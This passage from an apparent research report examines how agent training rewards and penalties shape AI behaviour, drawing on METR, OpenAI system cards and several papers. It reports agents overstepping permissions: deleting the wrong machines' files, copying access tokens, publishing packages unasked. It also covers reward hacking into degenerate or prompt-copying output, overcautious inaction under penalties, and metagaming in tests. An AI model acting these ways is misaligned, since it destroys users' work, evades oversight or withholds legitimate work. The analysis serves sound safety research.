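An agent can avoid breaking rules by never acting, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They produced it deliberately in a 30-billion-parameter model that was learning to write mathematical proofs. When they penalized each proof step that caused an error and gave no other reward, success collapsed to nearly zero in all three training runs. When they added a reward for making progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached a perfect score. Three other reward schemes, all without penalties, avoided this collapse in every run.

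Keeping an outcome reward helps only if success is likely enough. With a simple charge on the whole run, attempting a task is better than doing nothing when

chance of success > λ × expected number of violations

In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the model trained only on outcomes succeeded in 12.2% of runs and averaged 3.71 violations per run. At those rates, with any penalty above about 0.033 per violation, the agent would earn more reward by doing nothing than by continuing as before. It could also avoid the penalties by working more carefully, but that is harder to learn than doing nothing.

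A model can also avoid useful work while still producing output. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to write social media posts about news articles. Its reward depended on how closely a post resembled earlier posts that had attracted attention. In their first long training run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, it wrote the same post, containing only the article's title and a link, eight times in a row.

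They responded by penalizing posts that resembled each other. The model then began repeating phrases within a post, so they penalized that too. They eventually had five kinds of penalty, each between 0.1 and 0.3, while a good post typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. A creative post could trigger several penalties at once. The model ended up copying its instructions, including the system prompt that told it to write a post.

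If an original post earns 0.6 but has a 50% chance of triggering penalties worth 0.85, it earns about 0.18 on average, roughly half as much as a bare headline that reliably earns 0.35. None of the penalties was unreasonable by itself, but together they made caution the best strategy.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend that the maximum total penalty not exceed half of a typical positive reward. The exact threshold deserves little weight because their model was tiny by current standards and their figures are inconsistent. They give the original maximum as 0.85 in one sentence and 2.8 in another, and the 0.85 that remained after the cut exceeds their own limit. But a developer who penalizes deletions, tokens, questions and delays separately could also make the combined penalty too large.

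### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi attribute these failures to poor design and offer four rules to correct it. A penalty should apply to a specific action that a program can check, never to a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing. The invoice agent could be penalized for deleting a file it had not created, but not for wasting a turn.

The outcome reward should remain the agent's main reason to act, as it does in RLVP. In the proof-writing experiment, by contrast, the penalty was the only signal.

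Each penalty also needs a matching reward for the compliant action. Suppose run E in the group of failed invoice runs earns +1 for checking what the archive was before freeing space. The four rule scores become +1, −1, 0 and 0, and the credits become +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The idle run H no longer gains anything, and the agent has a positive example to follow. In their experiments, removing such rewards made learning slower and less stable.

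Finally, the agent must be able to discover the compliant action, and the check must be hard to fool. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent has to read an access file and request permission before it can write to a protected file. If it skips this procedure, the system reports success but writes nothing. The model never tried the right procedure, so no reward could reinforce it, and every method that relied on rewards alone stayed at zero success. One demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%, so RLVP starts training with a few scripted examples. It also phases out the penalties and credits once the agent complies, because keeping them in place can produce long, overly careful runs.

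The warning about checks that an agent can fool applies especially to language-model judges. In a customer-service experiment, a judge that agreed almost perfectly with the rule engine was useless as a source of penalties. Models trained with the judge committed 0.94 violations per run and completed no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 under the rule engine. Li and Shi blame the judge's false alarms, which occurred in roughly 6% of cases. The rule engine's success rate was 0.33 ± 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give, although Li and Shi call the rule engine decisive in every training run.

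Even a checkable rule can do harm. When Li and Shi applied general rules to tau-bench's airline tasks, such as confirming before making a change, the agent soon learned to avoid changes altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, prevented this collapse but didn't improve on the outcome reward. The average training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 under rules about which changes the policy permits. The agent still had to work out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no general rule covers that.

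This result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Li and Shi recommend penalties for rules that don't affect whether the agent completes the task, yet they explain the airline failure by saying that the general rules had no connection to success. Leaving a contracts archive alone has no connection to a correct invoice total either. The Terminal-Bench result shows that a penalty can work in such a case, perhaps because most tasks can be done without wiping a directory. An airline agent has to change bookings to do its job, so a rule that makes every change risky discourages it from doing that job.

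### OpenAI's training on conflicting edits

The clearest public example from a leading developer is OpenAI's reward to GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a simulated user's conflicting edits in place. With group-relative credit, this bonus is equivalent to a penalty for reverting the edits. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding, for example, 0.2 to every run that leaves the edits alone produces the same credits as subtracting 0.2 from every run that reverts them. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the reward or how it combined this reward with the one for completing the task.

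OpenAI has published results for several models on its evaluation of destructive actions. In April 2026, it added a harder test based on long runs, in which the agent had to undo its own changes without touching the user's. The last two columns show results from that test, and higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
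|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column of scores shows that GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions more often than its predecessor, as one would hope after the new training. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reward, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the improvement.

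On the harder test, however, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex in both respects. Learning not to revert a user's edits apparently didn't teach it to tell its own work from the user's when asked to clean up. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.5 on that distinction, and perfect reversions rose from 18% with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 52%. Preservation of user work improved only from 53% to 57%.

Other evidence in the same document suggests that the distinction remained difficult. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue recorded coding sessions of its employees from the same points, with simulated tool responses. GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own and ignored limits users set on code changes, though nearly all the problems were minor. A model rewarded for protecting simulated users' edits can therefore score better on a test of that behavior while making related mistakes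 more often elsewhere.

Until GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used cautious instructions to keep models from overwriting things. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the three GPT-5.6 models to work without these instructions, partly so that they could act more independently. It also introduced a combined measure that counts a run as successful only if the agent completes the task correctly and overwrites nothing it should have kept.

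| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing overwritten | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Nothing overwritten and task correct | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Sol, the largest of the three, overwrote data more often than GPT-5.5 but matched it on the combined measure. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from instructions to training but called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards." The comparison may be slightly unfair to Sol, because OpenAI tested earlier models with the cautious instructions in place, but it still suggests that the training didn't fully replace those instructions.

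The combined measure in the second row gives no credit for inaction. An agent that does nothing would score 0 on it, but 1.00 in the first row. If both rows describe the same runs, only half of GPT-5.5's runs without overwriting also completed the task, compared with 53% for Sol. A developer who looked only at the first row might choose an overly cautious model, while the second row shows whether caution kept the model from completing the task. But the second row alone doesn't distinguish an agent that fails harmlessly from one that destroys data, so it is sensible for OpenAI to publish both.

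The tasks are deliberately difficult, with user changes planted where the agent is likely to run into them, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also cover just one kind of collateral change. According to the same document, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 in other coding tests, though still rarely.

OpenAI has since changed its training again. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings. It lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the areas where OpenAI improved alignment, but its safety overview doesn't specify which actions the new grading penalizes or how heavily.

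## Whether collateral changes, resource use and user burden can be measured well enough to score

Penalizing disruption, or publishing it beside the success rate, requires measuring it first. Collateral changes are hard to define, hard to rank by severity and sometimes too rare to observe. Resource use is easy to count, but how much to penalize it depends on who pays for the resources. Measuring user burden requires users, which most tests don't include.

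### Three possible comparison states

A collateral change is a difference between the state the agent left behind and a baseline. The baseline could be the drive as it was before the run, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, or as a careful person would have left it. Suppose a colleague saves a photo to the drive during the invoice run, and a scheduled clean-up removes an old payroll backup. The agent sees a warning about the clean-up but doesn't pass it on.

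| Event | Differs from the state before the run | Differs from doing nothing | Differs from a careful person's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the contracts archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent enters the travel total | Yes | Yes | No |
| A colleague saves a photo | Yes | No | No |
| The clean-up removes the payroll backup | Yes | No | Yes |

Comparing with the state before the run counts the colleague's photo against the agent. Comparing with inaction avoids that but doesn't penalize the agent's silence about the backup. The third comparison probably matches most people's judgement in all four rows, but a program can use it only if someone has already worked out what a careful person would do. Tau-bench's expected database and SABENCH's list of authorized writes are both attempts to write this down in advance, which is practical for a short task on a small set of records.

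Several of the older penalties, including the one in attainable utility preservation, used inaction as the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an early study of such penalties, points out that an agent is then not penalized for damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing. For example, a car on a bend will leave the road if the agent driving it does nothing. The paper suggests using a better default, such as following the road, but notes that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

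An office agent can be in the same position if it is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, because stopping would leave half of them missing. A comparison with inaction would therefore not penalize the agent for losing those records.

Working out what would have happened without the agent also requires running a second copy of the environment with no agent in it. A developer can do this for a test container but not for a real company's mailbox.

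### Effects outside the log

SABENCH's grader works from the agent's tool calls, so it misses anything that happens after a call. If the agent emails Dana the wrong figure and she pays a supplier twice the next day, the extra payment doesn't appear in the record of calls. Coding agents would be even harder to grade. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the method would need permissions for particular files and folders, a way to extract writes from differences between files, and a check of whether the code does what the user meant. Even a complete comparison of files would miss effects outside the machine.

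OpenAI has also tried to recreate the surroundings in its tests on recorded coding sessions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a model simulated the tools using the exact codebase, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to connected services. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the imitation was fairly good. But a simulated server can only produce a plausible reply to a delete command, so it can't establish which real services would have stopped working.

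Sometimes the damage stays unknown even when the run is real. OpenAI describes a user who authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted files on three others and killed their running processes. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might have been lost. To measure the damage, a grader would need to know what was on that machine beforehand.

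### Grading severity

A count of changes gives a deleted archive the same weight as an unnecessary comment, so some developers rate severity. OpenAI rates it from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

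The top of this scale therefore depends on an action's purpose. An agent that carelessly destroys the only copy of a company's accounts stays at level 3, along with one that uploads some code to an unapproved service. That makes sense for a developer looking for signs of a dangerous model, but the levels are unsuitable for adding up damage. The scale also only ranks actions, so it doesn't establish how many level 2 actions are as bad as one at level 3.

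*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a rubric based on permission. For every change of state, an auditor must name the mandate that covers it or state that none does. In one example, a developer asks how to release a new version of a command-line program, and the agent explains the procedure and then publishes the package. This counts as severe under the rubric, because a question about method doesn't authorize anything. Neither a clear account afterwards nor the agent's judgment that the user was in a hurry excuses it.

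Strict rules like these should make auditors more consistent, but they still measure overstepping more directly than damage, since the developer may have been about to publish the same version anyway. A serious action can also leave little measurable change. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent kept a job running by copying a file of access tokens and two cache files to another machine. A comparison of the two drives would show three extra files and no losses, but the action is serious because of the access the tokens give.

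The 2018 study proposed giving each state a weight, because people care much more about some states than others. Someone has to choose those weights, which is most of the work for a drive with several hundred files.

### Tests with nothing to damage

A test can measure collateral damage only if it includes something the agent could damage, such as a contracts archive. A container built for a single coding task often holds little beyond what the task needs, so a reckless agent and a careful one can both finish with no damage recorded. Designers can add valuable items, as OpenAI does with users' edits, but the rate of incidents then depends on how many they add.

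An artificial environment may also change how an agent behaves. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a run will be graded or monitored "metagaming". It warns that a model may behave carelessly in a test because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment, and that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. OpenAI found very little metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol continued real sessions and considerably more in some artificial tests, particularly impossible coding tasks. A realistic environment therefore helps both by containing things worth protecting and by giving the agent less reason to think that nothing matters.

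Even a test in which an agent can cause harm needs a grader that can detect it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. They ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used language models to search the logs. They found, among other things, that some agents had paid for flights with the wrong card.

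### Events too rare for a benchmark

Suppose an agent does serious damage in 0.019% of its runs, or about one in 5,300. The expected number of events is the number of runs multiplied by the rate, so 500 runs, one for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, give

500 × 0.00019 = 0.095 events.

The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00019)⁵⁰⁰, or about 9%. To make that chance 95%, the number of runs has to be

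n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00019) ≈ 15,800.

| Runs | Expected events | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.095 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 15,800 | 3.0 | 95% |

A clean result on 500 runs is therefore weak evidence, because at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, more than thirty times the assumed rate.

Comparing two agents takes far more runs than catching a single event. If one agent does damage half as often as the other, a developer needs roughly 250,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, the 15,800 runs for catching a single event would cost about $29,000, and the comparison would cost about $900,000. At the $25 per task that Claude Opus 5 cost on SWEeper-Bench, the 15,800 runs would cost nearly $400,000.

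False alarms make this worse. In Li and Shi's experiment, the language-model judge that failed as a source of penalties gave false alarms in roughly 6% of cases. At that rate, a judge reading 15,800 logs would flag about 950 harmless runs along with the three real incidents.

Training may provide enough incidents even where testing doesn't. DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million outputs for R1-Zero. At a rate of 0.019%, the same number of agent runs would contain about 1,000 incidents, although few developers could afford that many because agent runs cost much more than answers to mathematics problems. Developers could penalize those incidents if a simple rule detected them reliably, as it might for a command that wipes a directory.

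Companies with many users can also estimate rare events from real traffic. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It simulated these turns by having the new model rewrite the last reply in existing conversations, and it warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Independent researchers rarely have traffic on that scale, so they mostly depend on tests with planted traps.

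### Four ways to treat resource use

Resource use can mostly be measured by keeping good records. Kapoor and colleagues' software records tokens and dollars for every run, although they had to deal with providers that count tokens differently and often change prices. They left out time because they ran hundreds of machines in parallel, and waiting for overloaded services would have distorted it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run.

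Once someone has the counts, there are four things to do with them.

| Treatment | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | A plain success rate | A $25 success and a $1 success look the same |
| Set a limit | 50 turns per problem on SWE-Bench Pro | Everything below the limit is free |
| Plot them against the score | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The reader has to choose a point on the curve |
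| Charge for them in the score | Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 | The designer has to choose the rate |

Before the current agents existed, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations must control for cost. It ran each of its coding agents five times on 164 programming problems and plotted accuracy against both dollars and time. Kapoor and colleagues do the same on a larger scale and mark the Pareto frontier, the agents that offer the best accuracy at a given cost. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of their nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and software cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

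A plot like this leaves the price to the reader. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27% at about a fifth of the cost. If o4-mini costs *c* per task, GPT-5 costs 5*c* and solves three more tasks in every hundred. The additional 4*c* per task is worth paying if

0.03 × value of a solved task > 4*c*,

which means the solved task must be worth more than about 133*c*. With *c* at ten cents, GPT-5 is the better choice for tasks worth more than about $13. A pharmaceutical company and a student could read the same plot and reasonably choose different models.

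Scores for resource use also depend on the unit. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but for dollars in only one. Its output cost $75 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a penalty per token would treat the two models' tokens as equally expensive. A penalty per dollar would change scores whenever prices changed. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, which would have raised its score without any change in the model.

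Plots also show when additional effort is wasted. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but current models are now plotted this way too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores on a set of abstract puzzle games against the cost per task and connects each model's points across reasoning levels. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 also presents results as curves across levels of effort. OpenAI estimates cost and response time by simulation and warns that real figures may vary substantially. It bases the response times on its fast service but the cost on its regular price, so a customer may not get that speed at that price.

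ARC-AGI-3 includes one resource, the number of actions, in its score. According to the news site The Decoder, the benchmark divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the agent took, then squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets (1 ÷ 2)² = 0.25. The human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players. This comparison gives the penalty a natural unit, but it requires recruiting ten players for every game.

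The score counts only actions that change the game, so it doesn't penalize reasoning, which appears only on the leaderboard's cost axis. In the invoice task, the same rule would count commands that change the drive but not how often the agent reread the invoices.

Plotting is better for a published benchmark because buyers value money and time differently. Training requires one number for each run, so a developer who wants a less wasteful agent has to choose a rate or set a limit.

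### Maintainers and test-passing patches

Some of the best evidence on user burden comes from code review. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether people would accept patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches and chose either to merge each one into the project or to request changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. Going by METR's sample sizes, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The failed patches were used to check separately whether the tests had rejected valid work, which they had done on just one of 27 issues.

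Maintainers also rejected some human-written patches. METR gave them 47 that their projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

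METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap is clearly real for these projects and models, but 24 points is a rough estimate.

The gap also isn't a measure of disruption. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons belong to different categories:

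- Core functionality: the patch doesn't fix the issue or has bugs. This is a failure of the outcome that the tests missed.
- Breaks other code: the patch touches unrelated code and causes breakage. This is a collateral change.
- Code quality: the patch is wordy or ignores the project's conventions. This is mostly user burden, because someone has to tidy the code or work around it later.

The mix varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. A pass rate alone would not have shown either pattern.

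METR had to decide for itself what to count. Some patches contained leftover debugging files, and METR removed them before the review because nobody had told the agents to clean up. That seems fair to the agents, but a maintainer who received such a patch would have had to delete the files. Another research team could have counted them as collateral changes.

The study has other limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer would revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable work. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, but only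 one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could reflect that maintainer's standards as much as the project's.

### Repair time

A merge decision is again pass or fail, but an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, estimated the burden in minutes. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches in detail, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation.

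The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a patch up to standard, and 26 minutes for the four that passed. That implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed. An outcome score gives the passing patches 1 and the failing ones 0, even though the passing patches needed more than half as much repair time. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so fixing a passing patch would take about a third of that time.

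These are subjective estimates from people who didn't maintain the projects, and METR calls them very rough. Four passing patches are also far too few for a reliable average. Minutes of work are still a promising unit, because they can cover answering questions, checking a result and restoring an archive, and a company already knows what an employee's time costs. Few benchmarks attempt these estimates because they require someone who knows the work. In the later study, METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch themselves, so it is feasible to collect such figures along with a verdict.

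### Simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users stand in for people. They ran the same GPT-5.2-based agent on all 165 tau-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators made the agent's job easier by being unusually cooperative. Many volunteered details at once, remained polite when the agent made mistakes and rarely complained. In one example, a person returning an air purifier gave short, partial answers and needed eight turns, while a simulator based on GPT-4o needed three. A developer counting turns with that simulator would have underestimated the customer's work by more than half, although the researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show the typical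 gap.

After each conversation, the participants rated user burden directly by saying whether the agent had asked too many questions and how much effort the answers took. These ratings, like those for efficiency and the other qualities in the survey, were nearly the same for runs that passed tau-bench's check and runs that failed it. A success rate on these tasks therefore contains almost no information about burden.

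Participants and the automatic check also disagreed about which runs succeeded. Participants considered 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They weren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see that the agent has put the wrong record in the database, but they are better judges of how tiresome the conversation was.

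Language models were poor substitutes for people in giving these ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. Stronger models also don't reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. They also cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which simulators with user profiles agreed better with human evaluations, so some kinds of profile may help.

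Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users sometimes overstate and sometimes understate an agent's success, so a developer can't correct for the error with a fixed adjustment. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on tau-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks of moderate difficulty, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator but 39.0% with people.

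The simulator's predictions were also considerably worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of attempts by African American Vernacular English speakers. An average based on simulated users can therefore hide that some people have to work harder than others to get the same result.

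Participants in both studies were playing a role, and someone returning an imaginary purifier may be more patient than someone who wants their money back. Seshadri and colleagues also used only 18 tasks. Even so, both teams agree that developers need to check simulators against people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with real users to see whether the ranking holds.

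Some kinds of user burden can be detected from the log alone, without involving a user. OpenAI tests for needless confirmations, which it defines as requests for permission when the task is clear and no policy calls for one. A grader could count these in every run, but the scoring would still need to give them a weight, since one extra question barely bothers a patient user and may make an impatient one give up.

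### A price for long answers

OpenAI's length adjustment for medical answers already puts a price on something close to user burden. On HealthBench Professional, which tests chat answers for clinicians, the formula is

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, which lowers its score by about 5.3 points. OpenAI reports a drop from 57.2 to 51.8. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate that longer ones lose them.

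The adjustment can reverse a ranking, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the corresponding formula to HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set, at a rate of 3.92 points per 500 characters. The medical model KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. Their adjusted scores of 25.3 and 41.2 imply unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39, so the adjustment turned KMed-31B's lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 16.

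Developers also respond to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose designers added a length target to its instructions because of the penalty, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At OpenAI's rate, that reduces the penalty by 4.7 points. The designers also found that answers below 2,000 characters scored worst, because they left out necessary information. Similarly, an agent penalized for every question might stop asking the ones that matter.

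OpenAI bases its rates on how much length inflates each score, so they range from 0.20 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Consensus to 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, although reading 500 characters takes about 20 seconds on either. If clinicians set the rates, they would have to decide how many points of quality 20 seconds of reading is worth, and an emergency doctor might choose a higher figure than a researcher.

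The length at which a penalty starts is also a choice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also estimates its penalty rate from how length affects scores, but it adjusts relative to the median answer length of the ten models it tests. That median was 1,151 characters for one kind of task. If every model's answers doubled in length, the median would double too and the typical answer would still not be penalized, whereas OpenAI's fixed starting point of 2,000 characters would penalize it.

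Length is unusually easy to measure because every answer has one and a program can count it exactly. Observing it doesn't take 15,800 runs, and there is no dispute about who caused it. Still, the example shows that a developer can publish a formula, explain where the rate came from and report the unadjusted score alongside the adjusted one for readers who reject the rate.

### Agreement between independent raters

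Developers could test whether a wider measure of disruption is ready for scoring. They could take several hundred agent runs from realistic workplaces, including many that succeeded, and give each one to at least three reviewers who don't know which agent produced it. One reviewer should own the affected files or accounts. Each reviewer would list the changes the task didn't call for and estimate the minutes or money needed to repair them. For some runs, someone should then do the repairs and time them.

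Existing studies cover only parts of this question. SABENCH's annotators judged permission but not cost, and *AgentRewardBench* reports no agreement figure for side effects. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, so its main results don't show how often two people would agree on the same patch.

Raters wouldn't have to agree on every minute, because if one person's estimates are always twice another's, both will rank the agents in the same order on disruption. Some comparisons also don't depend on how heavily disruption is weighted. On SABENCH, GPT-5.4 beats DeepSeek V3.2 on both goal completion and unauthorized writes, so it ranks higher whatever the weight. The weight does matter when comparing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash, which satisfied the goal in 7.4 more runs per hundred but made unauthorized writes in 4.9 more. GPT-5.4 is the better agent only if a run with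 an unauthorized write counts for more than about 1.5 completed tasks. Most raters would probably weight a stray comment on a support ticket well below that and a cancelled series of client meetings well above it.

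## What unpriced costs do to the policies that training selects

If leaving disruption out of the reward makes agents more destructive, even a rough measure of it could be worth including. The effect of leaving it out depends on how often disruptive methods succeed compared with careful ones, which can vary by task.

### Disruption that helps, hurts or makes no difference

Suppose an agent uses a forceful method in a share *q* of its runs and a careful method in the rest, and the two methods succeed at rates *F* and *C*. With an outcome-only reward,

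average reward = *q* × *F* + (1 − *q*) × *C*

The average rises with *q* if *F* is larger than *C* and falls if *F* is smaller. The damage doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects training only if it changes the success rate.

When careful and forceful methods succeed equally often, training favours neither on average. The agent mostly keeps the habits it started with, although chance can shift them. Take a group of two careful and two forceful runs, each with a 50% chance of passing. The update favours whichever method passes more often, which on average is the forceful one in 5 out of 16 such groups and the careful one in another 5. The resulting shifts can add up over a single training process. An agent can also carry over a habit that earned rewards on a different kind of task.

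Training favours the forceful method if it succeeds even slightly more often. When the drive is full, an agent that deletes the contracts archive can save the workbook straight away, while one that looks for something safe to delete may run out of turns.

Training can also fail to select careful behavior because of how developers built the environment. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old report", the folder contains two, and the agent guesses correctly 70% of the time. If nobody in the environment answers questions, asking ends the run and earns 0, while guessing earns 0.7 on average. A penalty of 1 for each wrong deletion lowers the average for guessing to 0.4, which is still above 0. Asking scores higher than guessing only when the penalty exceeds 2.33, and refusing the task would then score as well as asking.

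The formula treats this like any other case in which *F* is larger than *C*, but the remedy here is to simulate a user who answers. If the agent then succeeds 95% of the time, asking beats guessing even without a charge. The SABENCH experiment in which GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks once it had to ask permission also had no user to answer, and training in that environment would teach agents not to ask.

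### A break-even charge of 0.4

An invented example shows how large a penalty for disruption has to be. An agent has to restart a failed overnight job. The careful method, finding out what blocked the job, works in 60% of runs. The forceful method, deleting whatever is in the way, works in 80% of runs but destroys something the company needs in half of them.

With an outcome-only reward, the forceful method earns 0.8 on average and the careful one 0.6. If each destructive run costs *c*, the careful method earns more only when

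0.8 − 0.5*c* < 0.6, which means *c* > 0.4.

The break-even penalty for destruction is the difference between the two methods' success rates divided by the difference between their destruction rates. Suppose the forceful method succeeds 20 percentage points more often but destroys something in 5% of runs, while the other method destroys nothing. The penalty would then have to exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 completed tasks. Rare damage therefore needs a large penalty before it affects the choice of method. That may be reasonable, because a company that loses a file of little value once in twenty runs might well prefer the extra completed jobs.

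Failing any run that causes damage would also change the result. If destruction is equally likely in successful and failed runs, the forceful method would pass in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of runs, fewer than the careful method's 60%.

The next table shows how the example develops during training. The calculation assumes that the agent initially uses the forceful method in 10% of runs, and that each update multiplies the odds of that method by e^(0.1 × *g*), where *g* is that method's advantage in average reward. Real training is noisier, and the rate of 0.1 is arbitrary.

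| Charge per destructive run | Average reward of the forceful method | Forceful runs after 200 updates | Success rate | Runs that destroy something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 86% | 77% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 45% | 69% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 10% | 62% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 60% | 0.7% |

Before training, the agent succeeds in 62% of runs and destroys something in 5%. Training without a penalty for destruction would raise the success rate to 77% and make destruction more than eight times as common. A developer who tracks only the success rate would not see the increase in destruction.

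The penalty of 0.2 halves the destruction after 200 updates, but only by slowing the change. After another 200 updates, the penalized agent would also use the forceful method in 86% of runs. A small advantage has the same effect if training lasts long enough. A method that succeeds one percentage point more often would take 4,000 updates to go from 10% to 86% of runs, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

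### Conditions in the theory

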